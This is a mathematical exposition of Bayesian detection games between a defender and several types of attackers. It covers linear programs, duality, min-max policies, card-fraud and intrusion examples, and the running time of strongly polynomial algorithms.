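Line 6 does not apply, because the defender flags nothing all the time. The two equations from line 4 give α_b^2 = 0.8 and α_c^1 = 1/3, and the probabilities for a follow from line 2. The only solution is

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Type 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gain from detecting the attack | 1.73 | 4 | 2 |
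| False-alarm weight, w(v) | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The gain equals the cost for b and c. For a, the gain is far below the cost, and would reach only 4 even if both types always played a. Ordinary users produce a so often that the defender would never want to flag it.

Against these responses, no policy gives the defender a payoff above −5.73. With no flags, type 1 would gain 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 10 ≈ 4.67 on average and type 2 would gain 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 8 = 6.8, so the defender would lose about 5.73 per attack. Flagging b or c more often would reduce the attackers' gains by exactly as much as it increased the losses from false alarms. Flagging a would lower the defender's payoff.

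### Why the program has a solution

By Proposition 3, if the policy is min-max, the program has at least one solution, and every solution forms a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with the policy.

The first part depends on the game being nearly zero-sum. If each attacker's payoff included the defender's false-alarm costs as a bonus, the game would be zero-sum, and the attackers would behave exactly as before because they cannot affect that bonus. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game then has a value V, which is about −5.73 in the example. A min-max policy guarantees the defender at least V whatever the attackers do, and the attackers have a combined response that holds the defender to at most V whatever policy the defender uses.

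If the defender uses a min-max policy and the attackers use such a response, the defender gets exactly V. The response prevents the defender from getting more by changing the policy. The attackers cannot push the defender below V, so they cannot raise their own average payoff. The policy and the response therefore form an equilibrium. Each attacker type plays a best response, so line 3 holds, and the policy is a best response to the attackers, so lines 4 to 6 hold by Lemma C.1. Hence the attackers' response solves the program.

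For the second part, any solution satisfies line 3, so no type can gain by choosing differently. It also satisfies the balance conditions, so the defender cannot gain by changing the policy. These are the two requirements of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

The argument for the first part applies to any min-max policy paired with any response that holds the defender to V. So if a game has several min-max policies, an equilibrium response to one is an equilibrium response to all of them. Conitzer reports, citing a 2026 result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra, that equilibria also appear to be interchangeable in security games with typed attackers and limited guards, at least when the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

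The defender's payoff is V in every equilibrium of the detection game. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the attackers' payoffs can differ, because one min-max policy may let attackers gain more than another in exchange for fewer false alarms. Once the policy is fixed, however, each attacker type i gets G_i in every solution of the linear program.

### Testing a policy with the program

The proof that a solution gives an equilibrium does not rely on the policy being min-max. If the program has a solution for a policy not yet known to be min-max, the policy and the solution therefore form an equilibrium. Roussillon and Loiseau showed earlier that the defender's policy in any equilibrium is min-max, so the program has a solution if and only if the policy is min-max.

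Suppose the defender in the example lowers π(b) from 0.6 to 0.5. Type 2 now expects 8 − 10 · 0.5 = 3 from b, compared with 2 from a and 0 from c, so it must always play b. That alone makes the gain from detecting b equal to 0.5 · 10 = 5, but line 4 requires it to be 4. For type 1, b now ties with a and c at 2, but if type 1 played b, the gain would only rise above 5. The program is therefore infeasible, meaning no choice of probabilities satisfies all the lines.

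The defender in this case flags b too rarely. Going back to 0.6 would reduce type 2's payoff by 1, which gains the defender 0.5 because half the attackers are type 2. It would also add 0.4 in false alarms, so the worst-case payoff would improve by 0.1, from −5.83 to −5.73.

Flagging b too often also makes the program infeasible. At π(b) = 0.7, type 2 expects only 1 from b and always plays a. Type 1 avoids b as well, so the gain from detecting b is 0 instead of the required 4. The extra false alarms reduce the defender's worst-case payoff to −6.13 without lowering either type's highest payoff.

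Both faulty policies have best responses, and a scan would find them without revealing any problem. But neither policy has a best response against which the defender would want to keep it. For the policy with π(b) = 0.5, such a response would have to limit the defender to at most −5.83 under every policy. No response can do this, because the policy with π(b) = 0.6 guarantees the defender at least −5.73.

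Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, proved an early version of this result. Their defender watches an intruder for a fixed number of time slots and must decide whether it is a spy, who wants to attack a file server, or a spammer, who mostly attacks a mail server and follows a known random pattern. The defender chooses a threshold T at random and classifies as a spy anyone who attacks the file server at least T times. Their linear program finds the best response for the spy among those that keep the defender's payoff, for every T, from exceeding the current policy's worst-case payoff. If another policy has a better worst case, the dual program's objective has no upper limit, so by a standard theorem the original program has no solution.

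In exact arithmetic, infeasibility proves that the policy is not min-max. On a computer, rounding the detection probabilities can also cause it.

### One type of attacker

With a single type, each balance condition contains only one unknown. For every attack that the defender flags sometimes but not always,

α(v) = w(v) / D(v).

No linear program is needed. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the attacker assigns the rest to attacks that have the highest reward and that the defender either never or always flags, within the limits set by lines 5 and 6.

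If every attacker in the example were type 1, the min-max policy would be π = (0, 0.5, 2/3), which gives all three attacks a payoff of 2. The formula gives 4/8 = 1/2 for b and 2/12 = 1/6 for c. The remaining 1/3 goes to a, whose upper limit of 14/4 = 3.5 has no effect.

Dritsoula and colleagues had already found this pattern in their model, where the detection loss is the same cost c_d for every attack and every false alarm costs c_fa. The formula then becomes

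α(v) = ((1 − p_a)/p_a) · (c_fa/c_d) · P_0(v).

Everything multiplying P_0(v) is a constant, so the attacker copies the distribution of normal behaviour, but only over the attacks with the highest rewards, because attacks with lower rewards are not worth making. In one example, an attack can have any whole-number reward from 0 to 100, normal behaviour averages 20, and the constant is about 4.67. The attacker ignores every attack worth less than 23 and uses each attack worth more than 23 about 4.67 times as often as ordinary users do. The remaining probability goes to the attack worth exactly 23.

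The attacker resembles ordinary users because of the defender's indifference, not because the attacker has a direct interest in resembling them. The 2012 paper explains this using thresholds. If the defender raises the threshold by one, some false alarms disappear and some attacks get through. The defender is willing to use both thresholds only if these two effects cancel out, so the spy must be common wherever the spammer is common.

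When attacks are frequent or the penalty for false alarms is small, the copy may not use up all the attacker's probability. Another example from the 2012 paper has seven time slots, 80% of intruders are spies, and the penalties for detection and false alarms are both 10. The constant is only (0.2/0.8) · (10/10) = 0.25. The spy therefore copies the spammer about a quarter of the time and attacks the file server in every slot the rest of the time, although the defender always catches an intruder who does this. The spy expects to lose 3 either way, because the defender sometimes flags even intruders who leave the file server alone.

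In Roussillon and Loiseau's card-payment game, the detection loss is the payment amount and a false alarm costs a fraction ℓ of it. The amount cancels out of w(v)/D(v), so the thief again copies ordinary behaviour. With 0.172% of payments fraudulent, the constant is about 580 · ℓ. For ℓ = 0.006 it is about 3.5, so the payments that the defender flags some of the time can make up at most 29% of ordinary payments. For ℓ = 0.074 it is about 43, and the limit is 2.3%. This fits the policies Roussillon and Loiseau computed, which flag a 700-euro payment about 90% of the time for ℓ = 0.006 and about 10% for ℓ = 0.074.

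Attackers copy normal behaviour less closely when the detection loss varies from attack to attack. In Game 1, Roussillon and Loiseau's first test game, the detection loss depends on the attack's last digit, so it is 299 for attack 29 but only 30 for attack 30. With this type alone, the balance conditions give the following figures.

| | Attack 29 | Attack 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary behaviour | 0.9% | 0.5% |
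| Share of the attacker's choices | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Detection probability | 2% | 23% |

Ordinary users produce 29 more often than 30, but the attacker uses 29 only about a sixth as often. Each detection of attack 29 is worth so much to the defender that a few such attacks balance the false alarms. The same difference in costs explains the jagged detection policy that Roussillon and Loiseau found in this game, because a heavy penalty deters the attacker even when detection is unlikely.

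### Adding a second type

Game 1 also has a second attacker type, which gains 100 − r from an undetected attack r and so, unlike the first, prefers low numbers. If detected, it loses 300 minus 30 times the last digit of r. As in the earlier model, 20% of samples are attacks, the penalty for a false alarm is 140, and ordinary behaviour follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20.

Roussillon and Loiseau found that type 1 benefits when type 2 is also present. When the two are equally common, type 1 uses more rewarding attacks than it does alone, because the defender has less reason to look for it. When type 1 makes up 95% of attackers, its situation is close to what it would be alone, while the rare type 2 can use attacks that are more valuable to it. Solving the balance conditions with their payoffs gives the size of these effects.

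| Share of type 1 | Share of type 2 | Type 1's payoff | Type 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23 | |
| 50% | 50% | 24 | 83 |
| 95% | 5% | 23 | 87 |

The two types use different attacks in this game, so each balance condition still contains only one unknown probability. For an attack that only type i uses and that the defender flags some of the time, the condition gives α_v^i = w(v) / (p_i · D_i(v)). Halving p_i, the type's share of all attackers, doubles the probability the type can put on each such attack. The type then reaches a total probability of 1 with fewer attacks and can drop the least valuable ones.

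How well an attacker type does depends on which attacks it prefers as well as how rare it is. Type 2 does far better than type 1 even when they are equally common, because some of the attacks it prefers look like ordinary behaviour and flagging them causes many false alarms. Type 1 prefers high numbers, which ordinary users almost never produce.

In the example with attacks a, b and c, rarity has a larger effect. Suppose type 1 makes up 10% of attackers instead of 50%. The policy (0, 0.6, 1/3) is then min-max, and type 1's payoff rises from 2 to 6. Type 1 now always plays c. For type 2, all three attacks tie at 2, so both types can use c, and its balance condition is

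0.1 · 12 · α_c^1 + 0.9 · 6 · α_c^2 = 2.

Type 1 contributes 1.2, and type 2 must supply the other 0.8 by playing c about 15% of the time. The condition for b requires type 2 to play b about 44% of the time, which leaves 41% for a. These probabilities are easy to work out because type 1 has only one best attack. If both types had several and shared many of them, changing one probability would break other conditions, so they could no longer be solved one at a time.

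## Reading the attacker's response off the defender's own linear program

The calculations so far started from a finished policy. A defender without one can compute it with another linear program, whose dual variables give an equilibrium response for every attacker type. The derivation below shows this. It is not in the paper by Roussillon and Loiseau, who published the defender's program but wrote that its dual does not give the attackers' strategy.

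### Capping what each type can gain

Until now, G_i was the highest payoff that type i could reach under a fixed policy. The defender can also work in the opposite direction, by first deciding how much each type may gain and then flagging each attack just often enough to enforce that cap. Type i expects no more than G_i from attack v if

U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v) ≤ G_i, which means π(v) ≥ (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / D_i(v).

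This must hold for every type, and a probability cannot be negative. The smallest detection probability that enforces all the caps is therefore

π_G(v) = max{0, max_i (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / D_i(v)},

which is Definition 2 in Roussillon and Loiseau's paper. Suppose the cap is 2 for both types in the example. To hold type 1 to its cap, the defender must flag b with probability at least (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Type 2 requires (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, so π_G(b) = 0.6. Flagging b more often would only add false alarms.

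The caps in the example have lower and upper limits. Flagging everything cannot push either type's payoff below −2, and flagging nothing lets type 1 gain 10 and type 2 gain 8.

In the card-payment game, where the detection loss equals the payment amount A, the formula gives a detection probability of 1 − G/A for payments above G and zero for smaller ones. A policy that flags 700-euro payments about 90% of the time therefore caps a thief's gain at about 70 euros per attempt. It ignores payments below 70 euros and flags half of all 140-euro payments. The policy that flags 700-euro payments about 10% of the time caps the gain at about 630 euros. In both cases, G alone determines the detection probability for every amount. Because so few numbers describe the policy, a defender can also learn them from past data, as Roussillon (2021) does in the doctoral thesis *Apprentissage en présence de données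 stratégiques*.

### Finding the best caps

If every type gains exactly its cap, the defender's expected loss per attack is

cost(G) = Σ_i p_i · G_i + Σ_v w(v) · π_G(v).

Lower caps reduce the first sum but require more flagging, which increases the second. Caps that minimise this cost give a min-max policy, by Roussillon and Loiseau's Proposition 1. They maximise the defender's payoff, which is −p_a times the cost, so the best caps are the same.

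The table shows the cost of several pairs of caps in the example.

| Cap for type 1 | Cap for type 2 | π_G(a) | π_G(b) | π_G(c) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.583 | 6.07 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 5.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 9.00 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18.00 |

The best caps are 2 and 2, with a cost of 2 + 4 · 0.6 + 2 · 2/3 = 86/15, or about 5.733. Close to these caps, the cost is

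86/15 + (G_1 − 2)/3 + (G_2 − 2)/10 + 3.5 · max{0, 2 − G_1, 2 − G_2}.

Raising either cap increases the cost. Lowering a cap by a small amount d saves at most d/3 or d/10, but it adds 3.5d because the defender must start flagging a.

Checking nearby caps is enough because the defender's payoff is concave, so caps that no small change can improve are the best overall. The concavity follows from the cost. Each π_G(v) is the largest of a few linear functions of the caps, which makes the cost convex and piecewise linear, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that cost.

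The proof of Proposition 1 must cover caps that no policy makes exact, such as a cap of 1 for type 1 and 2 for type 2. To hold type 1 to 1, the defender must flag so much that type 2 can get only 1.75. The cost formula still uses 2 for type 2, so it gives 9, although the policy's worst-case cost is 8.875. The set of caps that a policy can make exact may also be non-convex, which rules out restricting the search to that set.

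Roussillon and Loiseau avoid the problem with two comparisons. Under π_G no type gains more than its cap, so the defender's loss is at most the value the formula gives. For any other policy, they take as caps the highest payoffs that the types reach against it. That policy must flag every attack at least as often as π_G does for the same caps, so the defender's loss is at least the value the formula gives. Hence no policy can bring the loss below the formula's minimum, and π_G with the minimising caps attains that minimum.

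### The defender's linear program

To turn the problem into a linear program, the defender treats the caps and the detection probabilities as separate unknowns and

minimises Σ_i p_i · G_i + Σ_v w(v) · π(v),

subject to:

- G_i ≥ U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v) for every type i and attack v
- π(v) ≤ 1 for every v
- π(v) ≥ 0 for every v.

Minimising lowers each G_i to type i's highest payoff. It also lowers π(v) to π_G(v) wherever false alarms carry a penalty. The example has five unknowns, and its solution is G = (2, 2) with π = (0, 0.6, 2/3).

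This is Roussillon and Loiseau's Proposition 2, except that the printed version leaves out π(v) ≥ 0. Without that condition, a solver could set both caps to 10 in the example and choose π = (−2, −0.2, 0), for a "cost" of 10 − 28 − 0.8 = −18.8, and still higher caps would lower the cost without limit. They evidently intended the condition, because the dual they print contains an inequality that would have to be an equation without it.

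They also note that one can reach a similar program without their analysis of the caps. The general method appears in von Stengel's *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022). To minimise the worst-case loss, a player replaces the opponent's best-response payoff with its least upper bound, which is the role G_i already had in the dual of the attacker's program. Summing these bounds over the types and adding the cost of false alarms gives the program above.

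In an ordinary zero-sum game, the two players' linear programs are duals of each other, so solving one player's program also gives an optimal strategy for the opponent. Von Stengel recounts that George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to John von Neumann in October 1947, and that von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Unlike an ordinary zero-sum game, the detection game has several attacker types and a separate limit of 1 on each detection probability, so its dual needs its own derivation.

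### Deriving the dual

Dual variables are also called multipliers. Let a_iv ≥ 0 be the multiplier of the constraint that G_i is at least r_i(v), and let μ_v ≥ 0 be the multiplier of π(v) ≤ 1. With the defender's unknowns on the left, the constraints are

G_i + D_i(v) · π(v) ≥ U_i^u(v) and −π(v) ≥ −1.

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding them all up gives

Σ_i G_i · (Σ_v a_iv) + Σ_v π(v) · (Σ_i a_iv · D_i(v) − μ_v) ≥ Σ_i Σ_v a_iv · U_i^u(v) − Σ_v μ_v.

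The right-hand side does not depend on the policy or the caps. It is a lower bound on the defender's cost if the left-hand side can never exceed that cost, which requires two conditions:

- Σ_v a_iv = p_i for every type i. The linear program allows G_i to be positive or negative, so its coefficient must match the one in the cost exactly.
- Σ_i a_iv · D_i(v) − μ_v ≤ w(v) for every attack v. Since π(v) cannot be negative, its coefficient may be smaller than the one in the cost.

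The dual looks for the highest such bound. It is to

maximise Σ_i Σ_v a_iv · U_i^u(v) − Σ_v μ_v,

subject to Σ_v a_iv = p_i, μ_v ≥ Σ_i a_iv · D_i(v) − w(v), a_iv ≥ 0 and μ_v ≥ 0.

Both programs have points that satisfy all their constraints, so by the duality theorem the highest lower bound equals the defender's lowest cost.

Let α_v^i = a_iv/p_i for each type i with p_i > 0. For each type, these numbers are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form an attacker response. The sum Σ_i a_iv · D_i(v) becomes Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v), which is the defender's gain from detecting v. A larger μ_v only lowers the objective, so at the optimum μ_v is this gain minus the false-alarm weight, or zero if that is negative. Thus μ_v is what the defender gains, net of false alarms, by always flagging v instead of never flagging it.

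The dual objective is then the defender's cost with no flagging, minus the net gain from each attack that is worth flagging. This is the lowest cost the defender can achieve against the response α. Suppose type 1 always plays c and type 2 always plays b. Without flagging, the defender loses 5 + 4 = 9. Flagging b saves 5 − 4 = 1 and flagging c saves 6 − 2 = 4, so the lowest possible cost is 4. The attackers can do better by mixing. Solving the dual gives the response that maximises the defender's lowest possible cost, which is the attackers' problem in the zero-sum game.

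### From multipliers to attack probabilities

It remains to check that the response from the dual meets every condition of an equilibrium response. For any policy and caps that satisfy the defender's constraints, and any multipliers that satisfy the dual's, the difference between the defender's cost and the dual objective is

Σ_i Σ_v a_iv · (G_i − r_i(v)) + Σ_v μ_v · (1 − π(v)) + Σ_v π(v) · (w(v) + μ_v − Σ_i a_iv · D_i(v)).

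Expanding the products confirms this, since most of the terms cancel. No product in the three sums can be negative, and the difference is zero at the optimum, so every product is zero, again by complementary slackness.

The products in the first sum are zero only if a_iv = 0 wherever r_i(v) < G_i, so each type uses only its most-rewarding attacks. The other two sums give the balance conditions:

| Detection probability | What follows for μ_v | What follows for the attackers |
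|---|---|---|
| 0 < π(v) < 1 | μ_v = 0 | Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) = w(v) |
| π(v) = 0 | μ_v = 0 | Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) ≤ w(v) |
| π(v) = 1 | μ_v can be positive | Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) = w(v) + μ_v ≥ w(v) |

These conditions, together with the requirement that each type's probabilities add up to 1, are the constraints of Proposition 3. Conversely, given any solution of the program in Proposition 3, set a_iv = p_i · α_v^i and let μ_v be the net gain from flagging v, or zero if there is none. All the products are then zero, so these multipliers solve the dual. The two programs therefore give the same set of responses.

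In the example, the defender flags b and c some of the time, so μ_b = μ_c = 0. Only type 2 can use b, so 10 · a_2b = 4. Only type 1 can use c, so 12 · a_1c = 2. Each type's multipliers add up to 0.5, which determines the remaining multipliers.

| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers for type 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| Multipliers for type 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Type 1's attack probabilities | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
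| Type 2's attack probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The attack probabilities match those from the separate program. The dual objective is 1/3 · 2 + 1/6 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 + 0.4 · 8 = 86/15, which equals the defender's cost, so both solutions are optimal.

The multipliers are attack frequencies because each one gives the effect of a small change in its constraint, as in the customs example. Suppose type 1 received an extra 0.3 each time it played attack a, caught or not. Half of all attackers are type 1 and they play a two-thirds of the time, so the gain per attack would rise by 0.5 · 2/3 · 0.3 = 0.1 on average across all attackers. Solving the defender's program again with this bonus raises the cost by exactly 0.1, to about 5.833.

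Solvers differ in the signs they give to multipliers, and keeping the factor p_a in the program's objective multiplies them by p_a. In the example, the multipliers for type 1 would then be 1/15, 0 and 1/30. Dividing each type's multipliers by their total gives the correct probabilities in every case.

### The remark in the published paper

In Appendix C, Roussillon and Loiseau write that the dual "does not give the attacker's equilibrium strategy", and they introduce the separate program of Proposition 3 instead. Yet the dual they print is the one derived above, with −α_v^i in place of a_iv. They accept that the values −α_v^i, divided by p_i, could make sense as attack probabilities, but they object to the rest of the dual.

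The multiplier μ_v of the constraint π(v) ≤ 1 is the defender's net gain from always flagging v, not a detection probability, so it need not stay below 1. In the example, all three of these multipliers are zero, although the defender flags b and c more than half the time. The objection that nothing in the dual keeps this multiplier within the range of a detection probability comes from writing it as π_v.

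The multipliers μ_v can also be well above 1. Suppose the defender loses 0.5 for a false alarm instead of 5, so that the weights fall to 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender's best policy is then to flag everything, which holds both types to −2. In one equilibrium response, type 1 divides its attacks equally between a and c, and type 2 between a and b. The multipliers are then 0.6 for a, 2.1 for b and 2.8 for c. They are net gains from flagging, so they need not be valid probabilities. Without flagging, the defender would lose 5.5 per attack. The three net gains also add up to 5.5, so the defender's loss under this policy is zero.

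Roussillon and Loiseau also object that the dual variables do not fit the balance conditions. These conditions follow from optimality, and the dual's constraints alone allow responses that violate them. For example, if type 1 always plays c and type 2 always plays b, every constraint holds with μ_b = 1 and μ_c = 4, but the gains from detection do not match the false-alarm weights. This solution is not optimal, because its objective value is only 4.

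They say the supposed failure occurs because the defender's program maximises a piecewise linear function and is not the standard program for a min-max problem. That distinction makes no difference in this game, because replacing each type's best-response payoff with its least upper bound produces the same program.

The error does not affect any of the paper's theorems, including Proposition 3. The conference version does not contain the remark, and the abstract of Roussillon's thesis does not discuss how to compute the attackers' strategy.

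### Which program to use

A defender who is computing the policy anyway should use the multipliers. Solvers normally report them with the solution, so finding the attackers' response takes only a division. The defender also does not have to decide which attacks tie exactly. The separate program requires that decision, and rounding at that step can make the program infeasible.

If there are several equilibrium responses, the solver returns only one of them, and an attack with a multiplier of zero may still be used in another. In the game with a small penalty for false alarms, type 1 never plays b in the response above. But both types could equally well play a 40% of the time and b and c 30% each, and the defender would still want to flag everything. A theorem that von Stengel derives from work by Albert Tucker implies that, in the detection game, a type uses an attack in at least one equilibrium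 response if and only if that attack is among the type's most rewarding attacks under every min-max policy.

The separate program is the better choice when the policy is already given. One could instead solve the defender's program from scratch and use its multipliers. If the given policy is min-max, this works even when the solver finds a different min-max policy, because equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, as Korzhyk and colleagues explain. But if the given policy is not min-max, the multipliers give a response to a policy that the defender is not using, and the result does not reveal the mistake. With π(b) = 0.5 in the original example, type 2 would still play a with probability 0.2 according to the multipliers, although its only best response is then b. The separate program would have no solution, which would show that the policy is not min-max.

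## Running time when every attack can be listed

Anyone who can list the attacks one by one can compute a best response, an equilibrium response and a min-max policy, though the three take different amounts of work. It is harder to tell whether the work can be bounded by the size of the lists alone, however many digits the payoffs and probabilities have. Researchers settled parts of this question only in 2024 and 2026.

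### How much there is to compute

Each of the m · |V| payoffs in a scan takes one addition to get D_i(v), one multiplication by π(v), one subtraction, and one comparison with the highest payoff so far. A scan therefore takes at most 4 · m · |V| steps, or 4,000 for 100 attacks and 10 types.

Roussillon and Loiseau count m · |V| variables and O(m · |V|) constraints (at most a fixed multiple of m · |V|) in the program for an equilibrium response. Most of these constraints limit a single variable. Only m + |V| of them link several variables. Each type has one, which makes its probabilities add up to 1, and each attack has one balance condition. The defender's program reverses these numbers, with m + |V| variables and m · |V| constraints that link several variables.

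| | Unknowns | Constraints that link unknowns | With 3 attacks and 2 types | With 100 attacks and 10 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium response | One per type and attack | One per type, one per attack | 6 unknowns, 5 constraints | 1,000 unknowns, 110 constraints |
| Min-max policy | One per type, one per attack | One per type and attack | 5 unknowns, 6 constraints | 110 unknowns, 1,000 constraints |

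With a single type, sorting can replace both programs. Raising the cap G by a small amount d lets the attacker gain d more, but it saves d · w(v)/D(v) in false alarms on every attack whose reward U^u(v) is above the cap. The defender should therefore add up w(v)/D(v) from the most rewarding attack down and set the cap at the reward where the sum reaches 1. If every attacker in the example is type 1, c contributes 1/6, b 1/2 and a 3.5. The sum passes 1 at a, so the cap is 2, as before. If the sum never reaches 1, the defender sets the cap at the lowest attacker payoff that any policy can enforce.

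Sorting 100 attacks takes about 700 comparisons, and the remaining steps take one division and one addition per attack. The procedure also works for the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, where D(v) is the same for every attack.

The linear programs for several attacker types remain manageable even when they are large. Roussillon and Loiseau tested their approximate training method on random games with four attacker types and up to 19 yes-or-no features. With 19 features there are 524,288 attacks, or about 2.1 million pairs of a type and an attack. They stopped at 19 because they needed the exact optimum for comparison, and each further feature would have doubled the number of attacks.

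### The length of the numbers

The input lists P_0(v) and C_fa(v) for every attack v, U_i^u(v) and U_i^d(v) for every type i and attack v, and the probabilities p_i and p_a. If the policy is given, the input also lists π(v) for every attack v. Each entry must be a rational number so that a computer can store it exactly.

*Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines the length of a whole number k as 1 + ⌈log₂(|k| + 1)⌉ bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The length of a fraction is the sum of the lengths of its numerator and denominator, so the detection probability 2/3 takes 6 bits and the rounded value 667/1000 takes 22.

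An exact number can have very many digits even when it can be described briefly. In Roussillon and Loiseau's artificial bank-fraud game, ordinary users' payments follow a binomial distribution between 0 and 25,691 euros with a mean of 88. The exact probability of a zero-euro payment is (25,603/25,691)^25,691, a fraction whose denominator has more than 113,000 digits. In practice, anyone who solves such a game rounds these numbers first.

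Roussillon and Loiseau conclude from their count that the attackers' program can be solved in time polynomial in m · |V|. Authors often use this wording as shorthand, assuming numbers of moderate length. Taken literally, it makes the stronger claim that the bound holds however many digits the numbers have. General linear programming theory could not support this claim in 2021, but the structure of this particular program does.

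### Polynomial and strongly polynomial time

In the single-type game, the defender could find the cap by repeated halving instead of sorting, and the number of steps would then depend on the number of digits. The cap lies between −2 and 10. At the midpoint, 4, only attacks b and c have higher rewards, and their ratios w(v)/D(v) add up to only 2/3, so the cap must be lower. At the next midpoint, 1, the sum is above 4, so the cap must be higher. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.01.

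That is enough when the rewards are 2, 6 and 10. If two rewards differed by only a billionth, the defender might need about 34 halvings to tell which of them is the right cap. The number of halvings grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits in the rewards, so halving takes polynomial time, but not strongly polynomial time. Sorting needs the same number of comparisons however close the rewards are.

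A strongly polynomial algorithm must also use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, and the numbers it computes must stay polynomially bounded in length (Végh, 2013, *A strongly polynomial algorithm for generalized flow maximization*). Without the limit on length, an algorithm could do a huge amount of work in a few operations on enormous numbers. For example, starting with 2 and squaring 50 times takes only 50 multiplications but produces a number with more than 10^15 bits.

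A scan meets all these requirements, but the standard polynomial-time methods for linear programming do not. Leonid Khachiyan published the first of them, the ellipsoid method, in 1979, and Narendra Karmarkar introduced interior-point methods in 1984. The mathematician Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers make each operation of the ellipsoid method slower and also increase the number of operations. Interior-point methods, like the halving procedure, shrink the distance to the best possible value by some factor at each step. They usually need a final rounding step to reach an exact solution.

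Éva Tardos found a partial way around this in 1986. As Dadush and colleagues describe it, the running time of her algorithm depends on the coefficients that multiply the unknowns, but not on the limits in the constraints or the weights in the objective. This already helps in the detection game. With a_iv = p_i · α_v^i as the unknowns, the main constraints are

Σ_v a_iv = p_i and Σ_i D_i(v) · a_iv = w(v), with ≤ or ≥ for attacks that the defender never or always flags.

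Every coefficient is either one or a detection loss. The shares of ordinary behaviour, the false-alarm costs and the frequency of attacks enter only through w(v), on the right-hand side. With Tardos's method, probabilities with 113,000 digits would therefore make each operation slower without increasing the number of operations. Only detection losses with many digits could increase that number.

### Two entries per column

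One can remove the dependence on the detection losses as well by using the positions of the zeros in the program. The table shows the constraints for the example with the policy (0, 0.6, 2/3), without the two variables that must be zero. The extra variable s_a ≥ 0 equals the unused part of the limit, which turns the inequality for a into an equation.

| | α_a^1 | α_c^1 | α_a^2 | α_b^2 | s_a | Required total |
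|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Attack b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Attack c | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In every detection game, each variable's column has at most two nonzero entries. The probability α_v^i appears only in the total for type i and the balance condition for attack v. Each extra variable appears in one row, with a minus sign if the defender always flags the attack. The limit α_v^i ≤ 1 needs no separate row, because non-negative probabilities that add up to 1 cannot exceed 1.

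The running time depends on how one writes the linear program. Including the equal-payoff condition from the earlier comparison of four methods, Σ_v α_v^i · r_i(v) = G_i, would add a third entry to each probability's column. Scanning the payoffs first and deleting the variables that must be zero keeps the columns short.

A program of this form describes a flow through a network. Each type sends one unit of probability along arcs that lead to its most rewarding attacks. The arc from type i to attack v multiplies the flow by p_i · D_i(v), which turns it into a gain from detection. In the example, type 1 sends 1/3 of a unit to c, the arc multiplies it by 6, and 2 units arrive, which equals the false-alarm weight of c. Networks whose arcs multiply the flow are called generalised flow networks. Végh notes that the multipliers can represent leaks in a pipe or exchange rates between currencies.

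The arcs often form a pattern simple enough that no general algorithm is needed. Suppose the min-max policy is unique, and exactly as many constraints of the defender's program hold with equality as the program has unknowns. Then, in each connected part of the network, the number of arcs plus the number of attacks that the defender never or always flags equals the number of types plus the number of attacks. Connecting these types and attacks takes at least one arc fewer than their total number. Each part therefore either is a tree (it has no closed loops) with exactly one attack that the defender never or always flags, or has exactly one loop and no such attack.

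The example is a tree with four arcs, which link b to type 2, type 2 to a, a to type 1, and type 1 to c. One can solve a tree by starting from its ends. Here the conditions for b and c each determine one probability, and each type's remaining probability goes on its arc to a. If the network contains a loop, one writes each probability on the loop in terms of the first, and the last condition gives a linear equation with one unknown. In both cases, computing the whole response takes a few operations per arc.

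Accidental ties add arcs to the network. When the penalty for a false alarm was only 0.5 in the example, the best policy was to flag everything, each type did equally well with all three attacks, and there were many equilibrium responses. Nine constraints of the defender's program held with equality, although it had only five unknowns. Solving from the ends could not start, because every type and every attack had at least two arcs.

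Végh gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for finding a non-negative solution to linear equations in which each variable appears at most twice, whatever the coefficients. It takes on the order of N^5 operations for N variables. Any solution to the attackers' program will do, so the algorithm handles every case. Its application to detection games is an inference from the form of the program, and neither Végh nor Roussillon and Loiseau mention the connection.

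Végh's method first turns the equations into two problems of maximising the generalised flow to one point. It then moves flow in amounts tied to a scale Δ that shrinks as the algorithm runs. When the flow on an arc is very large compared with Δ, a dual constraint must hold with equality in every optimal solution, so the algorithm can merge the arc's two ends and continue with a smaller network. Earlier methods kept Δ fixed for long stretches, and nobody could show that such an arc would appear soon enough. Végh lowers Δ during every elementary step, which guarantees that such an arc appears after a strongly polynomial number of steps.

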